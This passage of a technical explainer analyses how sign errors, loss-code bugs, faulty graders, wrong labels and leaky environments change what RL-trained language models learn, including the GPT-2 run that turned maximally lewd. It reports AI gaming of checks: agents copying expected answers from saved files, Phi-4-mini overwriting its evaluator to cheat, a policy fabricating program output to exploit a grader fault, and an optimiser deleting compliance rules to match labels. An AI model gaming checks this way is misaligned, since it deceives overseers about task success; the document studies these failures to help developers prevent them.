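where *Z*(*x*) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof takes one line. Substituting π* into the objective and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. It multiplies each of the original model's probabilities by e^(*r*/β), or by e^(−*r*/β) if the score is reversed.

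Take an excerpt with just three possible continuations, and let β be 0.5.

| Continuation | Original probability | Score | Best policy, correct sign | Best policy, score reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 0.50 | 1 | 88% | 1% |
| Neutral | 0.49 | 0 | 12% | 11% |
| Explicit | 0.01 | −3 | 0.0006% | 88% |

The explicit continuation almost disappears when the sign is correct. Reversing the score gives it a multiplier of e⁶, about 403, which raises it from 1 percent of the original model's output to 88 percent.

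The result depends heavily on how low the worst score is. If the explicit continuation had scored −1 instead of −3, reversing the sign would have raised its probability to only about 12 percent. The more heavily something is penalized, the less often the model produces it when the sign is right, and the more often when the sign is reversed. In OpenAI's task, the rule about explicit content was the strongest prohibition in the instructions.

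The sign error might also have flipped a milder penalty in the code, a fixed reward of −1 for continuations without a full stop in roughly the last third of their length. If the code reversed the sign after applying this penalty, such a continuation would have earned +1, which is still less than the +3 for explicit text in this example.

A larger β limits the damage. With β at 2 and the original scores, the explicit continuation reaches only about 5 percent under the reversed sign. But the penalty that Ziegler and colleagues used for published sentiment models was far too loose for this. They adjusted β to hold the KL divergence near 10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If a policy writes only explicit text but keeps the original model's preferences among explicit texts, its KL divergence is −log *q*, where *q* is the probability that the original model would have written something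 explicit. Ten nats corresponds to a *q* of about one in 22,000. If the faulty run had the same target, the penalty allowed a model to write only explicit text, even from openings where GPT-2 would hardly ever have done so.

A real run only approaches this optimum. In the experiment with the automatic classifier, Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the best attainable reward. Their correctly trained policies were still well short of it after two million continuations, though longer training mostly closed the gap. The calculation therefore shows the direction and strength of the reversed objective's effect, but it can't be used to work out what share of the faulty model's output was explicit at any given point in training. Ziegler and colleagues write that the model "quickly learned to output only content of this form".

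### What the labellers could have done

Nothing in the account suggests that the labellers made a mistake. Their judgements taught the reward model that explicit text was bad, and the reward model learned this well enough that the reversed training led the language model to keep producing explicit text. More careful labelling would have given the reversed training a more accurate target.

It is less clear whether the labellers saw the policy deteriorate. Ziegler and colleagues collected labels in two ways. In the offline version, labellers judged only text from the original model, so none of them would have seen the change. In the online version, they kept judging fresh text from the policy while it trained, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times. OpenAI says labels usually came back about 30 minutes after a sample was generated. Ziegler and colleagues don't say which version the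 faulty run used, but their proposed remedy relies on labellers seeing the output during training, which suggests it was the online one.

Their remedy is modeled on Toyota's Andon cord, which an assembly worker who spots a defect can pull to stop the line. They write that a similar mechanism could have prevented the outcome "by allowing any labeler to stop a problematic training process".

The idea looks sound for this bug, because people can easily recognise explicit continuations of harmless passages without knowing the code. But the labelling interface gave them no way to report the problem. Labellers could only enter the number of the best continuation, so someone shown four explicit ones still had to pick one, and the data would have looked normal. An earlier version of the task had asked for ratings from 1 to 10, so anyone who checked could at least have seen a long run of ones. The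 paper's account of the bug mentions "very low ratings", which fits the earlier version better, so the incident may date from then.

The cord would be harder to use for subtler faults. On the sentiment task, labellers agreed on the best of four continuations only 38 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. A labeller who found the text only slightly gloomier than the day before would have had weak grounds for stopping an expensive run.

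Another of the paper's recommendations would also make it harder for labellers to stop a bad run. Because collecting labels during training had caused so many practical problems, Ziegler and colleagues planned to switch to batches. They would collect a set of labels, train the policy to completion against a fixed reward model, and then collect the next set. Labellers would then see the policy's text only after a run had ended, too late to interrupt it, though they could still prevent a second bad run.

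At a steady rate, the online system sent labellers two continuations from the original model together with two from the current policy, to measure how often the current policy won. A policy that wrote only explicit text should have lost almost every time. If the faulty run collected these comparisons, an automatic check for a low win rate could have stopped it overnight without anyone intervening.

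### Where the retellings add to the story

Jai and Writer's video script, *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd* (2024), is a widely available version of the story. It gives the same explanation as above, with the penalty reversed twice and the score once. Jai and Writer acknowledge that OpenAI never revealed the details, and they present the deleted minus sign in their script as a guess.

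The script gives other details without that warning. In it, one researcher makes a typo and changes the code just before going home for the night. The paper mentions a refactor, but not who made the edit or at what time of day. The script also has labellers spend the night rating explicit text as harshly as they can, with each rating teaching the system to produce more of it. Ziegler and colleagues do not report this, though it could have happened if the run was online, since a retrained reward model would have learned to score the policy's latest text more accurately. The failure didn't require this feedback loop, because a fixed reward model that already gave explicit text its lowest scores would have been enough.

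The project was also more modest than it appears in the script. The task that went wrong was writing happy continuations of fiction, although Ziegler and colleagues did see their method as a step towards safer AI. According to the script, OpenAI was trying to bring GPT-2 into line with human values because the model would readily plan crimes or explain how to build bombs.

The paper calls the result "maximally bad output". A commenter in *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a forum discussion about whether such a mistake could be disastrous in a far more capable system, objected that GPT-2's output was "nowhere near maximally bad". Both descriptions are defensible because they use different scales. The model's output was close to the worst fluent text possible by its reward model's scoring, and that reward model was trained on people's choices between 24-token continuations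 of novels.

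## Which mistakes in the loss and update code change the objective?

Training code turns a grader's scores into changes to the model's weights. A mistake at this stage can make the model learn something nobody chose, even if the grader scores every output correctly. This section covers five such mistakes. None of them crashes the program, and some remained in widely used training libraries for more than a year.

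Some mistakes in the loss and update code change the optimum, which is the policy that training would reach if it ran indefinitely. Others change only how much each example counts or how fast the model learns. A change in weighting can still determine which policy a run produces, because every real run stops before it reaches the optimum.

### Treating a time limit as the end of the task

Many reinforcement-learning agents learn a value estimate *V*, which predicts the total reward still to come from each state. After each step, the code moves the estimate towards a target, which is the reward *r* just received plus the discount factor γ times the estimate for the next state *s*′. If the task has really ended, no more reward follows, so the target is *r* alone.

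Simulations also stop for a practical reason. Developers often cut an episode off after a fixed number of steps, so that the agent starts again somewhere else and gathers more varied experience. The mistake is to use the target for a true ending at such a cut-off:

$$\text{faulty: } y = r, \qquad \text{correct: } y = r + \gamma V(s').$$

Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step for staying upright, γ is 0.99, and the robot never falls. The value of being upright is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. The correct target at the cut-off is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, and the faulty one is 1.

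In a 1,000-step episode, only one target is wrong, but every other target includes the next state's estimate, so the error spreads backwards. If the robot can't tell upright states apart, its estimate settles near 1/(1 − 0.99(1 − 1/*T*)), where *T* is the number of steps per episode. This is about 91 for 1,000-step episodes and 50 for 100-step episodes.

The faulty target lowers the value of distant rewards more than that of near ones. Lowering every value by the same amount would do no harm, because the agent only compares values. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) demonstrated the problem in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, using a grid with goals worth 50 and 20 points in opposite corners. Each move subtracted 1 point, and episodes lasted at most three steps. With the faulty target, the agent always headed for the nearer goal.

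Their formula for the learned values shows why. Apart from the penalty for moving, each extra step of distance multiplies a goal's value by 0.66 instead of 0.99. From a square one move from the small goal and five from the large one, the small goal is worth 19 points and the large one about 43, but the faulty estimate for the large one is about 7. With the correct target, the agent learned to go for the large goal every time.

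The correction also helped simulated robots. A one-legged robot trained on episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements, particularly for two robots that often reach the time limit. It also notes that developers often don't document this detail.

Pardo and colleagues also used the correction to re-examine an earlier finding by Zhang and Sutton that agents can learn worse when they store and reuse many past experiences. On one of the original tasks, the number of stored experiences made almost no difference once the target was corrected.

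The repair can go wrong because training software often stores episodes one after another. The entry after a cut-off is then the first state of a new episode, and its value does not estimate how the old one would have continued. *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast routines for these calculations, therefore takes the continuation value as a separate input.

Sometimes the time limit is part of the task, and then *r* alone is the right target. Pardo and colleagues argue that the agent should then see how much time remains. When they gave the one-legged robot this information, it learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, gaining distance and then falling. This works well if the task is to travel far in 300 steps, but it is a poor way to walk. A reviewer needs to know which task the developers meant to tell whether the code uses the correct target.

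GRPO has no value estimate, so this exact error can't occur there, but a related question arises when a language model hits its length limit mid-answer. According to Gupta and Joshi, penalising cut-off answers adds noise to the reward, while leaving them out of the loss helps when the limit is short but not when it is long.

### Dividing each response's loss by its own length

GRPO, as published, averages over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses. A token in response *i*, which has advantage *A*ᵢ and length *L*ᵢ, therefore gets a weight of

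$$\text{with the division: } \frac{A_i}{L_i}, \qquad \text{without it: } \frac{A_i}{C},$$

where *C* is a constant such as the maximum length. Take a wrong answer with an advantage of −1. With the division, each token gets a penalty of 0.01 if the answer has 100 tokens and 0.001 if it has 1,000. With *C* set to 1,000, the penalty is 0.001 per token either way.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that the division favours shorter answers when they are right and longer answers when they are wrong. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote longer and longer answers during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that its reasoning was developing. Liu and colleagues suggest that the division caused part of this growth in length.

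They tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO and with a version they named Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". Answers grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising, but only GRPO's kept growing after it levelled off. On test problems, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, with no loss of accuracy.

Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. That division gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. If one of eight answers is right, it multiplies the advantages by 3.0, compared with 2.0 if four are right.

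Other evidence suggests that the length effect is real but often small. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so if length were unrelated to correctness, the push towards short right answers would on average cancel the push towards long wrong ones. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) makes a similar point and describes the effect as minor in GRPO but stronger in GSPO, a related method that compares whole responses instead of tokens. But length and correctness are often linked. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers were longer than right ones when Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with GRPO's averaging.

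Two more experiments give mixed evidence about the length bias. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) trained models with a simpler method that also spreads the advantage over a response's tokens. The model that learned from both right and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than one that learned from right answers alone. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated a comparison with the length bias removed and found the same trends.

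A simple calculation suggests that dividing by response length mainly changes the path of training, not the optimum. Suppose a model uses three methods equally often: a 1,000-token method that is right 60 percent of the time, a 100-token method that is right 55 percent of the time, and guessing, which is right 10 percent of the time. The average is about 42 percent, so the long and short methods both have positive advantages, but the division makes the update toward the short one about seven times as large. The model therefore shifts toward the short method first. Once it stops guessing, the average lies between 55 and 60 percent, so the short method's advantage is negative and the long method slowly replaces it. A run that stops early would end with the less accurate method.

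Whether the division is a bug depends on the algorithm. PPO's formula doesn't contain it, yet Liu and colleagues found it in all five public PPO implementations they examined, so those implementations departed from the formula. GRPO's published formula includes the division, so code that divides implements GRPO as intended.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a reason for keeping length normalisation. It makes every response count equally, which seems natural if the outcome matters rather than individual tokens. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead, which gives every token the same weight and long responses more influence. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), lists seven methods besides Dr. GRPO that leave out length normalisation.

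### Averaging the averages of unequal batches

A large batch of text seldom fits into a processor's memory all at once. The code splits it into micro-batches, works out a gradient for each and adds them up before changing the weights, a technique called gradient accumulation. The result should match what a single large batch would have given. Let micro-batch *k* have *n*ₖ tokens with losses ℓₖₜ, and let there be *K* micro-batches:

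$$\text{faulty: } \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{t}\ell_{k,t}, \qquad \text{correct: } \frac{\sum_k\sum_t \ell_{k,t}}{\sum_k n_k}.$$

With one micro-batch of 10 tokens and one of 1,000, the faulty formula gives each token in the small micro-batch a weight of 1/20 and each token in the large one 1/2,000. The correct weight is 1/1,010 for every token. If the average loss is 2 in the small micro-batch and 1 in the large one, the faulty code computes a loss of 1.5 and the correct code about 1.01.

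This can change the optimum if the same prompt has answers of different lengths. Suppose half the answers to a prompt are 10 tokens long and begin with "Yes", and half are 1,000 tokens long and begin with "Well". The correct loss trains the model to use each opening half the time. If each update combines one short answer and one long answer in separate micro-batches, the faulty loss trains it to begin with "Yes" 99 percent of the time. Real micro-batches usually mix several answers, which weakens the bias towards short answers.

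*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traces the error to pre-training code, where developers pack text into blocks of equal length, so averaging the averages gives the true average. Liu and colleagues suspect that the division by length in PPO code has the same origin. Both formulas were correct until developers reused them on responses of varying length.

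Other researchers had documented the averaging error in October 2024. Limozin and colleagues measured its effect by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 worked solutions with OpenRLHF, an open-source training library. Across six benchmarks, the model averaged 48.3 points when trained with the faulty code and 49.1 with the repaired code. The gain is about as large as the variation between their three runs, though the repair also made the training loss much less erratic.

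A second bug in the same setup lowered the average about six times as much as the first, although it did not change the objective. DeepSpeed, a library that OpenRLHF uses to save memory, passed only the first micro-batch's gradient to the optimiser and silently dropped the rest. Fixing this alone raised the average from 48.3 to 53.4, and fixing both bugs raised it to 54.0. If the data are shuffled, the first micro-batch is a fair sample of the whole, so the DeepSpeed bug made the updates noisier without biasing them towards any particular text.

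The averaging error makes a response's weight depend on which other responses share its micro-batch and on how many processors the run uses. It therefore doesn't give every response equal weight, which would be a defensible choice. A fix for length bias can also reintroduce the error. *Gazal-R1* (2025) describes a medical reasoning model whose training adopted DAPO's division by total token count but counted only the tokens in the local batch. The model's developers note that the results vary slightly with the size of that batch.

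### A KL penalty that does not pull

Nobody can calculate the KL divergence between two language models exactly, since that would mean summing over every possible text. The code estimates it from the outputs that the policy has sampled. The simplest estimate for an output *y* is the log-ratio log π(*y*) − log π_ref(*y*), the quantity that the KL divergence averages. The mistake is to put this estimate into the loss and let the software differentiate it. The two average gradients are

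$$\text{faulty: } \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y)\big], \qquad \text{correct: } \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\right].$$

The reference model has vanished from the faulty version, because its probabilities don't depend on the weights being trained. What remains is zero:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y) = \sum_y \nabla\pi(y) = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

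Suppose a policy chooses between two answers and, as before, a single weight *z* sets the probability of the first. The policy gives the first answer a probability of 0.9, and the reference model gives it 0.5. Raising *z* changes the log-probability of the first answer at a rate of 0.1 and that of the second at a rate of −0.9. The faulty gradient is the average of these rates, weighted by the policy's probabilities, which is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. The correct gradient is about 0.20 and would pull the policy back towards the reference. The penalty estimate still averages 0.37, the true divergence, so a chart of the penalty would look normal.

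This error removes the penalty from the objective, so the optimum depends only on the reward. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) tried to minimise the divergence with the faulty gradient on a small problem. The divergence rose, probably because the random errors in each update made the policy drift.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, expected the faulty version to train large models about as well as using no penalty, but it sometimes did worse. Qwen2.5-7B became unstable at two of the four penalty strengths (β) tested, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three. A gradient that averages zero still adds noise to each update, and a higher β increases that noise.

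Many runs also reuse outputs written by a slightly older copy of the policy. The average gradient is then no longer zero, as *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) points out, but it still does not depend on the reference model. Minimising the log-ratio lowers the probability of text that the older copy tended to write, so once the current policy differs from that copy, the update moves it further away.

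*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) describes a similar breakdown in a model that writes text by gradually filling in blanks. The estimated KL divergence fell well below zero, which a true KL divergence can't do, and the gradients grew out of control.

The repair takes one line:

```python
log_ratio = logp - ref_logp

kl_loss = log_ratio.mean()                      # faulty: gradient averages zero
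kl_loss = (log_ratio.detach() * logp).mean()    # correct gradient
```

Here `detach()` makes the software treat the log-ratio as a constant. Developers can also subtract the log-ratio from the reward, as OpenAI did in 2019, or add half its square to the loss. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that the squared version gives the right gradient but the wrong value for the divergence, while the plain log-ratio gives the right value but the wrong gradient. For long texts, the log-ratio should cover the whole output. Tang and Munos show that handling each token separately ignores how it affects later tokens.

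#### GRPO's version of the penalty

GRPO uses a different estimate of the KL divergence in the loss. It adds π_ref/π − 1 to the log-ratio, a term that averages to zero and makes the estimate less noisy. Differentiating this estimate gives the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), the divergence with the two models swapped. The regularising effect comes entirely from the added term, and Tang and Munos call this effect "completely incidental".

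The exchanged divergence is also zero only when the models agree, so it pulls the policy in the same general direction, but with different strength. In the two-answer example, the pull is 0.40 instead of 0.20. If the policy gives an answer a probability of 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.001, the pull is 0.5 instead of 1.7. The penalty is therefore weaker against text that the reference model would almost never write, which is where developers may need it most.

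GRPO's version of the penalty also changes the optimum. In the earlier example with three continuations, the intended objective cut explicit text to 0.0006 percent of the output. With GRPO's version, the best policy produces it 0.12 percent of the time, about 200 times as often.

GRPO's developers published this formula, and it has some support in practice. Shah and colleagues found that GRPO's was the only configuration with a wrong gradient that trained stably in their tests, although the configuration with the correct gradient produced better models. Training collapsed when they moved GRPO's estimate from the loss to the reward, so the fix that works for the plain log-ratio fails for this estimate. The researchers who studied diffusion models found GRPO's estimate unstable even in the loss and preferred the squared one.

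### Masks that cover the wrong tokens

A training example for a chat model contains text that the model should learn to write and text that it should only read, such as the user's question. A mask separates them. It assigns each token *t* a value *m*ₜ of 1 or 0, and only tokens with a 1 count towards the loss. A mask that has slipped by one place produces a formula that is hard to tell from the correct one:

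$$\text{correct: } -\frac{\sum_t m_t \log p_t}{\sum_t m_t}, \qquad \text{faulty: } -\frac{\sum_t m_{t-1} \log p_t}{\sum_t m_{t-1}}.$$

Here *p*ₜ is the probability the model gave to token *t*. The mistake is easy to make because a language model's output at each position predicts the next token. The code has to shift the text by one position before comparing it with the predictions, and shift the mask with it exactly once.

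Suppose a user asks for the capital of France and the training answer is "Paris." Special markers open and close each speaker's turn. The table shows which tokens count toward the loss under the correct mask and under masks shifted in either direction.

| Token | Probability | Correct mask | One place early | One place late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens the model's turn | 0.99 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
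| "Paris" | 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "." | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Marker that ends the model's turn | 0.95 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Marker that opens the user's next turn | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Average loss** | | **0.59** | **0.57** | **0.06** |

With the early mask, the model never learns to end its turn, so it may carry on after it has answered, but the loss barely changes. With the late mask, the model isn't trained to predict "Paris", the only token that contains the answer, and the loss looks ten times better.

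A mask can also include text that the agent didn't write. If an agent writes 200 tokens and receives 800 tokens of search results, a mask that includes the results makes them 80 percent of the tokens in the loss. After a successful attempt, the update makes the agent more likely to generate those results, so it can learn to invent search results instead of waiting for real ones. If the code also divides the loss by length, the agent's own tokens get a fifth of their proper weight, because the divisor is 1,000 instead of 200.

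Both kinds of mask error change the optimum because they change which text the model learns to produce. Developers can fix both by recording who wrote each token, building the mask from that record, and moving the mask together with the text. Training on the user's words can be deliberate, though. Pre-training applies the loss to all text, and a developer may want the model to learn the language of the questions as well as the answers. These reasons don't justify a mask that is off by one token.

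There are fewer measurements of the harm from these errors than from the other four mistakes. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book organised around failed training runs, has one chapter on masking tool calls correctly and another called "The Masking Bug That Silently Kills SFT" (supervised fine-tuning, or training on worked examples).

### Which libraries have corrected these mistakes?

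Corrections have reached some libraries and not others.

| Library | Mistake | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Gymnasium | Time limit treated as an ending | Reports endings and cut-offs separately (2024) |
| TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero, Open-Reasoner-Zero | PPO loss divided by response length | Present in March 2025 |
| verl | Average of averages | Corrected in November 2025 |
| OpenRLHF, Llama-Factory | Average of averages | Uncorrected in April 2026 |
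| DeepSpeed | Dropped micro-batches | Corrected by April 2026 |
| TRL, Open Instruct | KL estimate differentiated in the loss | Possibly affected in June 2025 |

*Gymnasium* (2024) describes a standard interface between agents and simulated environments, the successor to OpenAI's Gym. It reports termination and truncation separately, but learning code that combines the two signals into a single "done" flag still has the old error. For the KL penalty, Shah and colleagues published recommended settings for common libraries in December 2025, so getting the right gradient could depend on the user's configuration. Limozin and colleagues had also sent OpenRLHF a correction for the averaging error.

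Papers that relied on a faulty library remain uncorrected after the library is fixed. Several research groups had claimed that mixing supervised and reinforcement learning works better than doing one after the other, but they had compared their methods with models that the faulty code had probably weakened. When Limozin and colleagues reran the conventional sequence with correct code, it averaged 57.0 points on six maths benchmarks, compared with a best reported score of 53.2 among the five competing methods.

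## Which mistakes in graders, labels and environments change the objective?

A model learns the wrong thing if its outputs get the wrong scores, even when the loss and update code is correct. On a maths problem, a grader typically finds the final answer in the model's output, compares it with a reference answer and turns the result into a reward. If the model acts in a simulator or on a computer, the grader also relies on data from the environment. A mistake at any of these steps can reward outputs nobody wanted.

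### Reading the output

Parsing code has to do something when it can't find an answer or a rating. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a case in which the code filled in a default. One language model, the judge, rated software projects from 1 to 5 on qualities such as robustness. A second model repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions, and a program kept whichever version brought the ratings closest to reference ratings.

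At one point the second model replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without ratings, which caused parsing errors. The code that caught those errors recorded a 3 for every quality. The average distance from the reference ratings fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the program selected the instructions without a rubric.

A judge that always gives the same rating can do well on this measure. Suppose the reference ratings for four projects are 2, 3, 3 and 4. A judge that answers 4, 4, 2 and 5 is off by 1.25 points on average, while one that always answers 3 is off by only 0.5.

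This was prompt optimisation, which changes a model's written instructions but not its weights. The evidence is one engineer's field report, which is inconsistent about how the fault was found. Wahi writes that only a human audit caught it, but also counts it among the faults that automatic checks rejected.

The same fallback could do damage in reinforcement learning:

```python
try:
    reward = read_rating(judge_output)
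except ParseError:
    reward = 3
```

Suppose three of the policy's outputs score 1, 2 and 2, and a fourth makes the judge's reply unreadable, so it receives the fallback score of 3. The average is 2, so the fourth output has an advantage of +1 and becomes more likely. Once the outputs with readable replies average more than 3, the fallback score becomes a penalty.

A default score of zero can penalize good work instead. In another of Wahi's cases, new instructions asked an agent for a list of findings. The agent returned a list of correct findings, but the scoring script crashed because it could only read a different structure. Depending on the setup, the crash either stopped the run or gave the agent a score of 0 percent. With a zero score, the system rejected a good change.

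### Wrong reference answers

A default value also corrupted the reference answers in Wahi's system. Human reviewers had recorded whether contract clauses broke company policy, and a program converted their feedback into labels by checking the metadata for a particular string. If the string was missing, the program labelled the clause compliant, even when the reviewer's comment explained what was wrong with it.

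One agreement lacked tax clauses that the law required, but the program labelled it compliant. The agent being evaluated correctly pointed out the omission, and the judge marked this as a mistake because it contradicted the label. This optimiser also rewrote a prompt, and it deleted the tax-compliance rules from the agent's instructions to make its answers match the labels. Training a model's weights on the same label would also push it towards overlooking the missing clauses, because doing so would earn the reward.

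In both cases the code turned missing information into a definite value. If it had recorded "no rating" or "no label" instead, the developers could have left those examples out.

#### Labels that match the model's own mistakes

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, measured the effect of wrong labels on training. They started with a dataset from an earlier study, whose reference answers were supposed to be wrong answers produced by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In a sample of 20, eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the original answer key listed only one, and in other cases the checking software had failed to recognise a correct answer in a different form.

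Zhu and Kang used GRPO to train a model on 12,769 problems with wrong reference answers. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than a copy trained on correct answers, and about the same as a copy rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Smaller shares of wrong labels did less harm. Averaged over five benchmarks, the model scored 1.5 points lower when 10 percent of the labels were wrong and 9.8 points lower when all of them were.

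Labels like these reward the model for mistakes it already tends to make. The model's average reward was about two and a half times as high on the wrong labels as on the correct ones. When it had several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than before training. Gupta and Joshi also report that a gradient-correction method failed on these labels, even when given the true error rates, because it assumes that errors don't depend on the question.

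Random reference answers did even more damage, leaving the model below its starting accuracy. Unlike a grader that flips a minority of rewards, a random answer key rewards correct answers only by coincidence.

Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of mistakes that people had made. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Five models were 5 to 12 percent less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones. Zhu and Kang consider faulty graders easier to fix than faulty labels, which is plausible when thousands of people have each made different mistakes. But when a conversion program inverts the labels, as in Wahi's case, developers can correct the code and run it again, provided they still have the original feedback.

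### Comparing the answer with the reference

A checker that compares text character by character will reject "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2". So developers write rules for recognising equivalent answers, but *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) notes that even careful rules miss cases such as the same quantity in different units.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four checker configurations by rewriting reference answers without changing their meaning. Any rejection of a rewritten answer is a false negative, so nobody has to judge the results by hand. Two of the configurations used Math-Verify, a Hugging Face library. One was set to read LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and the other to read plain expressions.

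| Checker | Accepted, among forms it claims to handle | Accepted, among all 31,266 rewrites | Largest source of failures on forms it claims to handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-cleaning rules from DeepSeek's maths work | 95.2% | about 87% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Three-stage checker: text, then number, then algebra | 87.3% | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX | 79.9% | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation |
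| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | about 42% | Spaces and punctuation |

Xin describes the range from 53.8 to 95.2 percent as a result on identical inputs, but each figure leaves out forms outside that checker's stated scope. For example, the text-cleaning rules reject every unreduced fraction, but none of these rejections lowers their score. The third column uses Xin's counts to include all the rewrites. The first two checkers then score almost the same, and the gap between best and worst widens from 41 to about 45 points.

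Most of the failures come from formatting rather than mathematics. Both Math-Verify configurations reject the answer one half, written as a LaTeX fraction, if a full stop or a line break follows it. Spaces and punctuation account for 93 percent of failures in the configuration that reads LaTeX. The two configurations disagree on 49.9 percent of the rewrites, so changing one setting in the library can change which correct answers earn a reward.

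The three-stage checker also accepts some wrong answers. Its numerical stage allows a relative error of one part in 10,000:

```python
accepted = abs(answer - reference) <= 1e-4 * abs(reference)
```

The line allows an error of 0.9999 when the reference is 9,999, so it rejects 10,000, but it allows an error of exactly 1 when the reference is 10,000, so it accepts 10,001. Xin found that the checker accepted none of the answers that were off by one when the reference was below 10,000, and all of them from 10,000 up. The acceptance rate across the whole test was 16 percent, which doesn't show this threshold. A relative tolerance makes sense for measurements such as length, but not for exact counts, such as the number of ways to seat some guests.

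### Turning the result into a reward

The three-stage checker crashed on 12.7 percent of the equivalent rewrites and accepted the rest. How a crash affects training depends on the code that converts the checker's result into a reward. If that code gives a crash zero reward, it penalises the model for writing 12/36 instead of 1/3. If it excludes the output from the update, the model loses a training example but doesn't learn to avoid unreduced fractions.

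Thresholds can also cause mistakes. In Wahi's contract system, an agent had to quote the passage that broke a rule. The code measured the overlap between the quotation and the reference passage, dividing the number of tokens they shared by the number that appeared in either, and passed the quotation if the result was at least 0.5. An agent that quoted only the 18 tokens that mattered from a 40-token passage would score 0.45 and fail. A policy trained on this result would learn to copy the surrounding boilerplate.

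### Errors in the environment

Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face, and the arm turned the brick upside down instead of stacking it. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), who ran the experiment, attributed this to a reward calculated from the wrong reference point on the brick.

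Flipping the red brick earned reward because the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face. If both bricks have height *h*, that face is at height *h* both when the red brick sits on the blue brick and when it lies upside down on the table. The red brick's centre would be at 1.5*h* when stacked and 0.5*h* when flipped, so measuring from the centre would have distinguished the two positions. Measuring from the bottom face is a specification error if the programmer meant to use the centre and typed the name of the wrong point, but not if the programmer chose the bottom face deliberately.

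Files left in a workspace can also change what earns a reward. In early runs of Wahi's contract tests, agents could open saved results from previous evaluations, which contained the expected answers. The agents copied these answers and passed all 47 cases. With the files and tools removed, agents given the same instructions passed 68.1 percent of the cases. Both setups correctly compared outputs with the expected answers, but the first also rewarded agents for finding those answers on disk.

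Write access can be worse than read access, because a policy that can edit its tests can make them pass. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Microsoft's Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. The model ended up cheating in 99.9 percent of its attempts and solving only 1.2 percent of problems on the first try.

### Why the pattern of errors matters more than their rate

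A policy can learn to trigger grader errors that depend on what it writes, but not random ones. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* compared the two kinds by planting faults in an otherwise exact grader for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Each row of the table is a separate 500-step training run of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which got 20.6 percent of the sums right before training.

| Planted fault | Accuracy after training |
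|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Rejects half of all right answers at random | 84.1% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common LaTeX marker | 85.2% |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the right one | 69.2% |
| Accepts any output that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts any output that contains "python" | 0.6% |

The grader that accepted half of all wrong answers at random cost 3.4 points. The "python" fault applied only to outputs containing one particular word, but it wiped out almost all of the model's ability to do the task. (Accuracy did not fall from 85.6 to 0.6 percent within one run. The "python" run started from about 20 percent, like the others.)

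In the "python" run, the model learned to write a short program and then make up the program's output, giving −33.054 for a sum whose answer is 79.637. In the "Certainly" run, it opened with the trigger word and then usually worked through the sum properly. Accuracy still stopped improving early, because once nearly every output began that way, the grader accepted right and wrong answers alike.

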